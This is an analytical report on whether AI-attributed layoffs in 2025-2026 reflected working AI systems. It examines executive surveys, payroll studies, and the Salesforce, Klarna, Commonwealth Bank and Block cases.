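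Companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their workforce by an average of 0.7% in 2026, while smaller companies expected slight growth. The researchers weighted the answers to resemble the whole economy and estimated 501,836 fewer jobs in 2026, under 0.4% of the workforce, with a 95% confidence interval from about 262,000 to 741,000. Finance and high-skill services account for three-quarters of the expected loss. In manufacturing, construction and low-skill services, the confidence intervals include zero.

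The press reported this as a forecast of layoffs. In the Fortune article *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*, Angelo (2026) divided 502,000 by the roughly 55,000 AI-attributed cuts that Challenger counted in 2025. But the finance chiefs gave a net change in employment. If a company doesn't replace ten retiring clerks, their total rises by ten, and new hires at a small firm lower it. Neither affects Challenger's count. That count for January to November 2026 was 2.6 times the figure for the same months of 2025, which doesn't show that the finance chiefs were wrong, because they weren't forecasting Challenger's count.

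Angelo also reported that 44% of finance chiefs planned AI-related job cuts. The survey question was which roles and responsibilities AI would replace. Half of the companies answered that it would replace none, 6% weren't sure, and 44% named at least some. Those 44% were not necessarily planning layoffs, since a company can hand data entry to software and give the clerk other work. They did, however, expect somewhat lower employment.

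### The companies that saw no effect

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how AI had affected employment at the executives' own companies over the past three years. About 90% answered "no impact", with shares of 95% in Germany, 89% in the US and the UK, and 81% in Australia. US executives reported that AI had reduced employment by an average of 0.09%, or about one job in 1,100.

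The same executives expected AI to affect employment more over the next three years. About a quarter thought it would reduce employment at their companies, and the average forecast was a fall of 0.7% across the four countries and 1.2% in the US.

The survey by Yotzov and colleagues is probably the most reliable for the typical company. Central banks backed three of its four national surveys. In the US and the UK, recruiters phoned the executives to confirm who they were, and nobody paid them to take part. These precautions matter because Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups were impostors. The researchers also compared the US and UK panels with official statistics over ten years and found that the employment growth companies reported closely followed the national figures.

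Most companies are small and never announce a layoff, so the large employers in the headlines could be making many poorly justified cuts even if nine out of ten companies in a survey saw no effect.

### Staff cuts that pay for AI

These surveys did not cover whether companies had cut jobs to find money for AI. Gartner asked about this in August 2026, when it surveyed 150 finance executives at organizations with at least $250 million in annual revenue. *Enterprises risk undermining AI returns* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 54% planned to fund higher AI spending in 2027 by cutting headcount and costs in selling, general and administrative work, which is overhead such as the sales force, accounting and human resources.

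It would be easy to conclude that more than half of large companies are firing people to buy AI, but the 54% combines staff cuts with other savings. Woollacott gives a breakdown:

| Where the money for AI comes from | Share of organizations |
|---|---|
| New money that increases the total budget | 46% |
| Savings on headcount or consultants | 25% |
| Other departments' budgets | 23% |
| Cuts to other software | 15% |
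| Savings from AI already in use | 4% |

The shares add up to 113%, so some executives must have named more than one source. Only a quarter named headcount, and that answer includes consultants, whom a company can drop without laying off staff.

The 4% in the last row, about six companies, is most relevant to Forrester's claim. If AI were already doing the work of many employees, more companies should be able to pay for next year's AI with savings from this year's. But some may have listed such savings under headcount, since a finance chief whose chatbot made 50 human agents unnecessary could reasonably choose either answer.

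Cuts to fund AI also don't have to shrink the company. According to Gibson, 70% of the organizations expected AI-driven automation to reduce their overhead staff, but only 41% planned to cut their total workforce and 43% planned to increase it in 2027. With 150 respondents, the difference between 41% and 43% is too small to be meaningful.

### Why the answers differ

| Survey or estimate | Who answered, and when | What it measures | Result |
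|---|---|---|---|
| Davenport and Srinivasan | 1,006 executives worldwide, December 2025 | Past cuts in anticipation of AI | 60% of companies |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, November 2025 to January 2026 | Effect of AI on employment over three years | None at about 90% of companies |
| Baslandze and colleagues | 734 US finance executives, around the end of 2025 | Expected net change in jobs in 2026 | Under 0.4% of jobs |
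| Gartner, July 2026 | Gartner's own analysis | 2025 layoffs tied to productivity gains | Under 1% of layoffs |
| Gibson, on Gartner's survey | 150 finance executives at larger organizations, August 2026 | Plans to fund AI from overhead cuts in 2027 | 54% of organizations |

Company size explains much of why surveys and employment data can differ and still all be accurate. In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 companies, 50 have 5,000 employees each and 950 have 50 each. Thirty of the large companies cut 100 jobs each because of AI, and 38 of the small ones cut one job each. A survey of only the large companies would find that 60% had cut jobs because of AI, while a survey of all 1,000 would find that 93% had seen no effect. A count of jobs would show that 3,038 out of 297,500, or 1%, were gone.

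Surveys of very large companies show high rates of job cuts. In another Gartner survey, of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 80% reported workforce reductions, according to Angelo (2026), though many had cut staff regardless of whether they had adopted AI. Rates also vary by industry. When Goldman Sachs polled its bankers in October 2025, they reported that 11% of their client companies were cutting jobs because of AI, compared with 31% of those in technology, media and communications, according to Fortune (2025). A survey made up mostly of technology companies will therefore show a much higher rate of AI-related cuts than one that includes builders and restaurants.

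Company size probably can't explain the whole gap between 60% and the 11% of American companies that reported any effect to Yotzov and colleagues, so the wording of the questions must matter too. Suppose a chief executive has frozen hiring because she expects a chatbot to take over some of the work next year. Asked whether AI has affected employment, she could honestly say no, because the chatbot hasn't done anything yet, or yes, because without AI she would have hired. Davenport and Srinivasan asked explicitly about actions taken in anticipation of AI, so their survey would have counted the freeze. Gartner's figure of under 1% excludes it by definition, because it requires productivity gains, which a chatbot the company doesn't yet have can't have produced.

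Three of the five results also date from around the end of 2025, before employers announced most of the AI-attributed cuts of 2026. They are good evidence about the companies Gownder described in January, but a company that had no working AI then could have some by December.

### Using AI and having AI that does the work

Figures on how many companies use AI are of limited help because researchers survey different companies and define "use" differently. In some surveys, an executive who lets staff draft emails with a chatbot can count as a user. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 78% of American companies used some form of AI. The US Census Bureau put the share at 18% in December 2025 and about 25% a year later, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The consulting firm McKinsey estimated in 2025 that 88% of organizations used AI in at least one part of the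 business.

Spending gives a better idea of what AI these companies have. Among the companies with at least 500 employees that Baslandze and colleagues surveyed, the median planned to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, and the median per employee was $258. More than half of large companies' spending went on subscriptions, services and training. The median budget would pay for chatbot licenses for some of the staff, but it seems unlikely to cover a system that takes over the jobs of several hundred people. However, about 30% of these companies planned to spend more than $1 million, and those that announce AI-driven layoffs may well be among them.

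Gartner found in another survey that only 22% of organizations had successfully spread AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. This gives Forrester's warning little support, because a company can replace the people who handle refund requests with AI even if its legal department doesn't use any.

An AI system that had replaced a large part of a company's staff should affect its operating profit. McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 37% of companies saw any effect of AI on operating profit, the same as before, so most of the other 63% probably don't have such a system. The 37% overstates how many companies do, since AI can also raise profits by increasing sales. Kelly (2026) reports in *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’* that when Gartner asked specifically about cost savings from AI productivity gains, only 3% of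 organizations had achieved the savings they wanted.

The finance chiefs reported larger productivity gains from AI than their own revenue and employment figures implied. The gains they reported for 2025 were close to those implied by their revenue and employment forecasts for 2026. Baslandze and colleagues think the reason is probably a delay, because staff who get faster at a task still spend time learning and experimenting before the company earns anything from it. An executive who sees the faster work could therefore sincerely believe that the company needs fewer people, and cut jobs before knowing whether it does.

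### Jobs that companies never fill

A company can reduce its workforce because of AI without laying anyone off. Suppose it has 1,000 customer service agents, and 300 of them leave in an ordinary year. If it replaces only half of those 300, it has 850 agents a year later. The 150 people it would otherwise have hired lose out, probably without knowing it, and the change produces no layoff announcement, WARN notice or unemployment claim.

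Companies often seem to respond to AI by hiring fewer people. Of the executives Davenport and Srinivasan surveyed, 29% said they were doing so. Some of the British companies surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues explained how they would make the reductions they expected from AI, and about two-thirds of those reductions would come from hiring fewer people. Finance chiefs told Gartner that they expected headcount to grow by 2% in 2026, down from 6% in 2025, according to CIO Dive, although AI is only one possible reason for the slowdown.

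Payroll records can show when employers stop hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used a sample of records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month through June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with, then compared how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

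There was no widespread loss of jobs in the sample. Employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. An economist at the labor market analytics firm Lightcast, discussing other data, told *Human Resources Director* in October 2026 that AI was not replacing workers "en masse."

Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19% below what it would have been if it had kept pace with the other three groups. That shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

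The gap came from hiring. Young workers left their jobs less often after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Large-scale layoffs would have had the opposite effect. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study with tentative evidence that AI-exposed graduates in California lost their jobs more often, so their result may not hold everywhere.

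### Is AI the reason companies hire fewer young people?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Their best evidence that it did is that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where people mostly use it to assist with their work. The gap also kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, so expensive borrowing is a poor explanation.

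Education is a bigger problem, because exposed occupations employ more graduates, and graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons. Without adjustment, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well brings it to 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Education, rather than AI, may explain much of the gap. Or AI may be good at what graduates learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect on employment.

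According to Work Forward, two Google economists also questioned the timing in the earlier version of the study, in which half of the apparent AI job losses had occurred by June 2023. They found it implausible that within six or seven months of ChatGPT's release, companies all over the country had decided that AI could replace junior staff, built the systems and reorganized the work. This is a strong argument against working systems as the cause of the early decline. It is a weaker argument against expectations about AI as the cause, because a manager can stop hiring on the day he reads about ChatGPT. The objection also doesn't explain why the gap has continued to widen since 2025.

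Evidence from other countries is mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the US and the UK. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not visibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Canadian companies also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI. A general shortage of openings hits first-time job seekers hardest, regardless of the job's exposure to AI.

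### Why payroll data cannot test one employer

Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, this wouldn't show whether a particular employer had working AI when it cut jobs. An occupation's "exposure" describes what a language model could do with its tasks, not what any employer has installed.

Three insurers could stop hiring junior claims staff for different reasons, and their payroll records would look the same. The first has a tested system that processes simple claims. The second has no such system, but its chief executive expects to have one next year. The third is losing customers and would have stopped hiring anyway. Forrester's claim is about the difference between the first two, and Gownder's scapegoat argument is about the third.

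Several researchers have tried to solve this by comparing companies that have adopted AI with companies that haven't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that adopters often differed from other companies before they adopted AI, that adoption is hard to measure, and that anticipation can distort the comparison. For example, a company that has stopped hiring because it expects AI, but hasn't bought any, would count as a non-adopter. Its missing hires would make AI's effect on the adopters look smaller than it was.

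## Was the AI in place where companies cut customer service staff?

Customer service is the easiest place to check whether an employer had working AI when it cut jobs, because service departments count their calls, chats and minutes, and some companies publish the counts. Salesforce, Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia all had AI dealing with customers when they cut service staff or announced cuts, unlike the Forrester clients who "haven't even started." But in all three cases the AI took over less of the staff's work than a reader would infer from the best-known figures.

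### What "half of all contacts" means

Executives usually describe customer service AI by the share of contacts (calls, chats and messages) it handles, which can be very different from the share of the work it does.

Suppose a team gets 6,000 simple contacts a week, such as password resets, which take four minutes each, and 4,000 hard ones, such as disputed bills, which take 15 minutes each. That makes 84,000 minutes of work. The company then installs AI that resolves 5,000 of the simple contacts. It can truthfully announce that AI handles half of all contacts, but the AI saves only 20,000 minutes, or 24% of the work.

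Some customers will also come back because the AI didn't solve their problem. If a tenth of the 5,000 phone, and each call takes ten minutes because the customer has to explain everything again, the calls take up 5,000 minutes of staff time and the saving falls to 15,000 minutes, or 18%.

If each employee spends 28 hours a week on contacts, the team needed 50 people before it had the AI and needs 41 now. If a manager hears "half" and cuts 25 jobs, the remaining 25 people have to do the work of 41.

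Even this example overstates the staff time the AI saves, because it treats every contact the AI resolved as one that staff would otherwise have handled. A chat window on a help page also attracts people who would otherwise have read an article or given up. Their conversations add to the AI's count without saving staff time.

### Salesforce

Salesforce sells software that companies use to manage their customers, including Agentforce, an AI product that answers customers' questions and that Salesforce uses on its own help site. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2025) in September that he had cut his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads." He also said that AI had held about 1.5 million conversations with customers, about half the total, and that people had held the rest, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc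 Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*.

Salesforce's AI system was in place and had been running for most of a year. The company put it on its help site in October 2024 and at first offered it to about 10% of visitors. It held 126 conversations in the first week, few enough for the managers to read them all. Nine months later it was holding 45,000 a week and resolving 84% of queries without human help, executives told VentureBeat.

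The same executives said the number of support cases had fallen by only 5%. Tableau, which is part of Salesforce, also says the AI prevented about 5% of potential cases.

These figures are consistent if most of the AI's conversations never replaced a support case. At 45,000 conversations a week and 84% resolved, Agentforce was resolving about two million a year. Salesforce says its support team still receives around two million requests a year, so a 5% drop is roughly 100,000 requests. By this estimate, only about one resolved conversation in 20 spared the staff a case. The other 19 customers might otherwise have found the answer themselves, since the help site gets over 60 million visits a year. The estimate combines figures from different dates, and a growing customer base could hide part of the AI's effect, but the gap between two million resolved conversations and 100,000 fewer requests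 is very large.

Five percent of 9,000 employees is 450, close to the number of people Salesforce said it had moved. In May 2025 its chief financial and operations officer, Robin Washington, said that about 500 customer service workers had taken new roles that year, for a projected saving of $50 million a year (Shein, 2025, *Salesforce 'Reduced Some Hiring Needs' With AI*). The AI's measured effect on cases could explain those 500 moves, but not the loss of 4,000 jobs, or 44% of the team.

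Salesforce wrote that the support team had shrunk "through attrition and redeployment," so by its account the 4,000 lost jobs were not all dismissals. A spokesperson quoted by People Matters said the company no longer needed to "actively backfill support engineer roles" and had moved hundreds of people into sales, professional services and similar work. If "hundreds" means at most 1,000, then at least 3,000 people, a third of the team, left within about a year and Salesforce replaced none of them. That is possible but seems high for skilled technical staff. Benioff may have included contractors or compared two differently defined groups.

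CX Today's *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* cites an angry LinkedIn post by a former employee who called Benioff's account a lie and the AI "not ready for primetime." A single post is weak evidence, and the company's own 5% is a better reason for doubt. The article also points to ServiceNow, a rival that kept its headcount steady while AI deflected 75% of its support queries, so handling a high share of contacts with AI doesn't by itself force a company to cut staff.

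Salesforce reports that customers give its AI about the same ratings as its human staff. Its executives said that at first the AI passed only 1% of conversations to a person, and the team celebrated. Then the team read the conversations and found frustrated customers asking for a human while the AI kept trying to help. Salesforce made it easier to reach a person, and the share rose to about 5%. A low handoff rate can therefore mean either that the AI works well or that customers can't reach a person.

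The share of questions that Salesforce says the AI resolves has also changed:

| Conversations handled so far | Share resolved | When |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million | 84% | Mid-2025 |
| 2.6 million | 63% | About a year after launch |
| 4.3 million | 70% | June 2026 |
| Over 5 million | More than 63% | Later in 2026 |

The figure could have fallen from 84% because the AI got worse, because Salesforce adopted a stricter definition of "resolved," or because customers started asking harder questions. An outsider can't tell which, and 84% was the figure in circulation when Benioff talked about the 4,000 jobs.

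Salesforce has a strong commercial reason to credit its AI, because it uses the results from its own help site to advertise the product: "We know it works because we have run it ourselves." In June 2026 it agreed to buy Fin, which makes AI for customer service, for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). Benioff had been more careful a few weeks before the podcast. He told Fortune (2025) that AI resolved 85% of the company's customer service inquiries, but according to the magazine's summary of his view, AI wasn't reliable enough to fully automate jobs away.

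There is no sign that the support jobs have come back. In April 2026 Salesforce was still saying that it managed headcount by leaving support roles unfilled. It has also laid off other staff, including 133 in Washington State and San Francisco in August, in its third round of the year. *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* (Stan, 2026) reports that the official filings did not cite AI, although Benioff credited it. *'To Say I'm Gutted Is An Understatement'* (Kanchwala) reports another round in November, the size of which Salesforce had not disclosed.

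A working AI system took over some of the support work at Salesforce, probably enough to account for several hundred of the job cuts. Salesforce may have cut the other 3,000 or more jobs in anticipation of better AI or as ordinary savings. All the figures, including the unflattering ones, come from the company.

### Klarna

In early 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, launched an AI assistant built on OpenAI's technology. After one month it announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also claimed that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and finished in under two minutes instead of 11, according to FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*.

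The 700 was Klarna's estimate of how much work the assistant did, though later accounts often described it as the number of people Klarna had replaced. The estimate is not obviously inflated, because 700 people working 160 hours a month would have just under three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. The earlier 11 minutes presumably included waiting, or time when an agent was handling several chats at once.

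Klarna expected its customer service staff to fall from 3,000 to 2,300, according to Sumability's *Klarna's AI Assistant Handles 2.3M Customer Chats, Cutting Work of 700 Employees*, an automated news summary. If so, the AI took over 67% of chats but was expected to reduce staff by only 23%, a gap much like the one in the invented example. Part of the gap may exist because some customer service work doesn't arrive by chat.

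Accounts differ on how Klarna cut jobs. Computer Weekly reports that its workforce fell from about 5,500 to under 3,000, and that AI took on the work of people who left through natural attrition. CX Dive (2025) reports that Klarna laid off workers and paused hiring in 2024 as it prepared to go public. Both may be right, since a company can lay off some people and not replace others. The 5,500 also includes staff outside customer service, such as engineers and marketers, so the drop can't measure the effect of a customer service chatbot.

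Service then got worse, and in May 2025 Klarna said it had returned to hiring human agents, according to Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges*. Yet in its financial report for the first quarter of 2025, Klarna said that customer satisfaction had held steady. It also said that customer service costs had dropped from $0.32 to $0.19 per transaction in two years, according to CX Dive.

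An average rating can hide this kind of problem, because higher ratings from the many customers who get a simple question answered in two minutes can offset those from a smaller group who have a disputed charge and can't reach anyone able to fix it. The assistant also didn't cause all of the fall in costs, since the two-year period began in early 2023, about a year before the launch.

Klarna kept its AI assistant and gave it more work, although critics often cite it as a company that replaced people with AI and had to undo it. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Kate Leggett, a Forrester analyst, told CX Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted on their AI strategy." Klarna had a working system and relied on it for too much, so her criticism differs from Gownder's complaint about companies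 with no AI ready.

The customer service jobs that returned may differ from the ones that were cut. Klarna planned to use people for "VIP service" and tested a scheme in which agents, some recruited from its own customers, log in when demand is high, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Working a few busy hours is not equivalent to the full-time job an agent lost. It is unclear how many agents Klarna has hired.

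Miller (2026), in *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges*, reports that by June 2026 the assistant was handling about 1.3 million inquiries a month and doing the work of around 800 people. That is a little over half as many conversations as in its first month, but the work of more agents. If both sets of figures are right, Klarna now credits the AI with about twice as much work per conversation. The AI may be handling harder questions, or Klarna may have changed how it counts. Klarna (2026) reported 27% higher revenue for the second quarter than a year earlier, so the business has not obviously suffered, but revenue depends on far more than customer service.

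Klarna's record is consistent with a working AI system that took over a substantial part of the work, after which the company cut costs further because it expected the system to do more than it could. As with Salesforce, the operating figures come only from the company. Its decision to hire people again is more credible than its boasts, because reversing course was embarrassing for a company that had called itself a pioneer.

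### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

The Commonwealth Bank case involved far fewer jobs, but the evidence is better because a union challenged the bank's explanation before a tribunal and the bank backed down.

In June 2025 the bank, Australia's largest, introduced an AI "voice bot" on its customer inquiries line. The bot asked callers what they needed and passed them to the right specialist when necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank said it also automated simple queries. In late July the bank confirmed it was cutting 45 jobs as it moved some tasks to AI, Reuters (2025) reported.

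The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. Even if that was true, it was a poor reason to cut 45 jobs, because it comes to 44 calls per job per week, or about nine a day. If each call took ten minutes, 12 employees like those in the invented example could have answered them all. The reduction was also less than 1% of the total, since the bank's contact center handled about 50,000 calls a day, according to Microsoft, which supplied much of its technology.

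The bot could also have saved time by sending callers to the right person sooner. Ten seconds saved on each of 250,000 calls a week would equal the work of about 25 people. But the dispute was about the number of calls, which the staff who answered them said was going up.

Members of the Finance Sector Union reported that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, before the next hearing, the bank withdrew the cuts. Management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months, according to the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank said its error meant "the roles were not redundant." It apologized and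 let the 45 employees keep their jobs, move to another role or leave. The union later reported in *Another 11 CBA roles saved, redundancy dispute continues* that the bank had also restored 11 jobs in other departments.

The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, accused the bank of using AI as a cover for cutting secure jobs. The facts fit a hasty mistake at least as well. When the bank announced the cuts, it had only a few weeks of results from the bot and about 220 open frontline jobs in its retail division. If it only wanted fewer staff, it could have started by leaving those jobs unfilled. But the union says the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes, which would make sense if managers already knew that the volumes didn't justify the cuts.

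If the cut was a mistake, the bank cut these jobs in anticipation of AI, even though it already used AI every day. It could have told Forrester's analysts that it had a live AI application, but the bot mainly sorted calls, and the 45 employees answered them. A company needs a system that does the particular work it is cutting, and needs to watch that system long enough to know that the work has gone away.

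The union's original complaint was also about jobs moving abroad. In *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*, the Finance Sector Union counted 90 job cuts, including those of staff in Australia who answered customers' online messages. The bank's Indian operation did the same kind of work and was advertising for more people. Cheaper labor is a plausible cause of the messaging cuts, even though the bank had AI in the same department.

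The bank kept cutting jobs in 2026, mostly outside customer service. *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the union had counted more than 1,000 job cuts for the year by September, while the bank said more than 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles. Few of these cuts have a documented link to a particular AI system. In an earlier round of about 120 cuts, automation directly affected six jobs, all at the bank's subsidiary Bankwest, according to *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026).

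In July the bank gave workflow automation as one reason for cutting another 276 jobs. In *CBA accused of using fake redundancies to offshore more Australian jobs* (2026), the union said the bank was again advertising similar jobs in India, which the bank denied. In a separate dispute over 283 technology jobs, the Finance Sector Union said the bank's own review found that jobs in India were replacing two of them, and that the bank withdrew 30 advertisements there. Two is far fewer than the union suspected, but the bank probably would not have checked without the dispute.

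### The bank's chatbot and a price per answer

The Commonwealth Bank has had more success with written messages. It added generative AI to its messaging service in November 2024. Customers were already sending more than 50,000 inquiries a day, and the existing software could not answer about 10% of them (Commonwealth Bank, 2024). Microsoft reports that the service resolved about 84.6% of self-service conversations from start to finish in May 2026.

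The 84.6% figure uses a stricter measure than the 90% figure, because a chatbot can answer a question without solving the customer's problem. The lower number therefore does not necessarily mean that the chatbot got worse. It also covers only customers who used the self-service option. Both figures come from the bank and its supplier, and no one has published how many of these customers phoned afterwards. Still, by the time of the second figure, the system had been running for 18 months at a bank with millions of customers, which is much better evidence of working AI than a pilot or a plan.

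Despite this apparent success, the bank announced in June 2026 that it would spend A$140 million on improvements that included more branch staff and better support for people with complicated problems, such as scam victims (Willing, 2026, *CommBank Invests AU$140MN in Human Support for Complex Customer Service Needs*). If AI takes the short, easy conversations, the ones left for people are on average longer and harder, as in the invented example. The company may need fewer employees, but they must be able to help customers with serious problems, such as someone who has just lost their savings.

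In July 2026 Salesforce introduced an option under which business customers pay only when its AI resolves an inquiry. There is no charge if the person asks for a human or leaves unsatisfied, according to CXM's *Salesforce Unveils Help Agent With Outcome-Based Pricing*. This is more persuasive evidence that the AI works than an advertised resolution rate, because Salesforce isn't paid when the AI fails. The definition of "resolved" also matters more under this pricing, since someone has to decide whether a person who silently closed the chat was satisfied.

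Before cutting staff, a company that buys AI this way can find out how much work the AI takes over. The bill shows how many inquiries the AI resolved, and the company's phone records show how many of those customers called back.

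## Was the AI in place where companies cut engineers and office staff?

Some office work is nearly as easy to count as customer service calls. According to *The AI layoff trap* (Stoller, 2026), the coaching company BetterUp had AI take over scheduling job interviews and gave the employees who had done it other work. Anyone with access to the calendar could check that. But engineers, recruiters and managers spend most of their time on work that can't be counted this way, so a company's claim that AI has replaced them is much harder to check.

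Block, a payments company that cut about 4,000 jobs in February 2026, has published a lot about its AI tools, but its figures still leave much of the cut unexplained. There is less public evidence about the AI tools at Amazon, Snap, Meta and Microsoft.

### Why a share of the code is not a share of the work

Company systems log every change software engineers make to a program, so executives like to report how much of their code AI writes.

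Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them writing code. The engineer spends the other 28 deciding what to build, checking colleagues' changes, sitting in meetings and finding out why something broke. AI then takes over all of the writing, and the engineer spends four hours a week checking the code it produces. The company can truthfully announce that AI writes 100% of its code, but it has saved eight of the engineer's 40 hours, or 20%. AI may help with the other 28 hours too, but the share of code written by AI doesn't measure that.

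Faster coding can also create work for other people. In LeadDev's *The latest tech layoffs have all the hallmarks of AI washing* (2026), Vinny Costa, an engineer who worked at a large gaming company until the end of 2025, said the extra output from AI coding tools meant more decisions and meetings for product managers, analysts and middle managers. This is one engineer's experience, but it explains how a company can measure a real gain in one department without needing fewer people overall.

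A smaller team may also drop some of its work. If a company closes a product and lays off the 50 people who ran it, no person or machine does their work anymore. Customers notice within a day when a call center drops work, because nobody answers the phone. But if engineers stop testing old software or a finance team stops checking small invoices, it may take a year for anything to go wrong.

### Block's tools before the cut

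Block owns Square, which processes card payments for small businesses, and Cash App, which lets consumers send, spend and borrow money. On February 26, 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that the company would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He explained in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," and that a much smaller team using the tools Block was building could do more and do it better. In a note to staff quoted in Fox 5 NY's *Block layoffs* (2026), he said that Block was not in trouble and that "our business is strong."

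Some of the tools existed. In early 2024 Block began building goose, an AI agent, which is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks, not just answer questions. At an investor event in November 2025, Block (2025) said that an employee could tag a bug report and goose would prepare a diagnosis and a possible fix "with almost no human in the loop." Block had also introduced g2, which lets employees who can't program set up automated workflows.

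Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operations chief, told Estrada (2026), in *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*, that Goose had been in daily use for about 18 months. Building one model for judging lending risk used to take a quarter, she said, and staff had done it in a fraction of that time. She also cited a 40% increase per engineer since September, although it is not clear whether this refers to code shipped or to tool use.

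Even on the generous reading, a 40% gain is not enough to justify cutting 40% of the staff. The remaining 60% would each have to produce two-thirds more to do the same work. A 40% gain would let a company do that work with about 71% of its staff, a cut of 29%. That assumes the gain applies to everything an engineer does, and to the recruiters, designers and risk staff, for whom Block gave no comparable figure.

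### How Block arrived at 4,000

Ahuja told Estrada that managers across Block built their plans from the bottom up and that its leaders did not start from a target, unlike the chief executives in Gownder's anecdote.

*Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026) reports a podcast interview in which Dorsey described how Block decided the size of its layoffs. Block's leaders asked for the "minimal number of people" they would need to keep the service running, then to comply with regulators, and then to meet the growth they had promised investors and rebuild the company around AI. They arrived at a staff cut of about 40%. They kept some extra people in case they had made mistakes, and Dorsey said they had.

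This is better planning than Gownder's anecdote describes. But any company can ask how few people it could run on, with or without AI, and Block's answers depended on what managers expected the tools to be able to do soon. Ahuja called the cut part of "a two-year journey," but Dorsey said the company went from exploring the idea to carrying it out in three weeks.

Burleigh's account of the timing is also a little off. She reports that Block's leaders tried out AI tools over the Christmas holidays and found models such as Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 much stronger than earlier ones. But Anthropic and OpenAI released those two models in early February 2026, about three weeks before the announcement. Either earlier models had already convinced Dorsey, or he decided after very little experience with the new ones, which would have left Block little time to measure their effect on its workload.

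Ahuja acknowledged that the remaining employees would have more work in the near term. If AI had already taken over what the 4,000 people did, the remaining employees would have had little extra work to take on.

Block's own staff don't seem to have understood the plan either. Business Insider interviewed seven of them, and none was clear on how the transformation would happen, according to *Is Block's Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether* (Bersin, 2026). LeadDev reports that several former employees told The Guardian that AI advances did not explain the cuts. One of them distinguished what was technically possible from the chief executive's "own interpretation of how AI works." People who have just lost their jobs aren't neutral, and an engineer may not know what the tools do in another department. Still, the layoffs reached people who knew the technology well, including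 a woman who had joined Block to build AI and lost her job within weeks (Fortune, 2026).

Michael O'Grady, who co-wrote Forrester's January forecast, told LeadDev that computing and mathematical occupations made up "quite a small share" of the jobs AI was likely to make redundant. He inferred that many AI-attributed cuts at technology companies could be about profit. This is a reason to look harder at Block, but a forecast for an occupation can't establish what one company's software can do. AI's coding ability also improved quickly after the forecast.

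### The code figures after the cut

Block reported much stronger figures within a few months:

| Period | What Block reported about AI and its code |
|---|---|
| Early April 2026 | Its Builderbot tool was making 15% of code changes almost on its own, with a person approving the release |
| First half of April | AI tools reviewed over 90% of proposed changes |
| Mid-April | Code changes per engineer were more than 2.5 times the January level |
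| June | AI agents helped write and review nearly all code changes |

The April figures come from Block's *Form 8-K* (2026) and the June figure from Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026).

Block's layoffs could account for some of the "2.5 times", because it is an average and the layoffs changed who was counted. Suppose 60 engineers each make ten changes a week and 40 each make two. The average is 6.8. If the company lays off the 40, the average rises to ten, a 47% increase, although nobody is working any faster.

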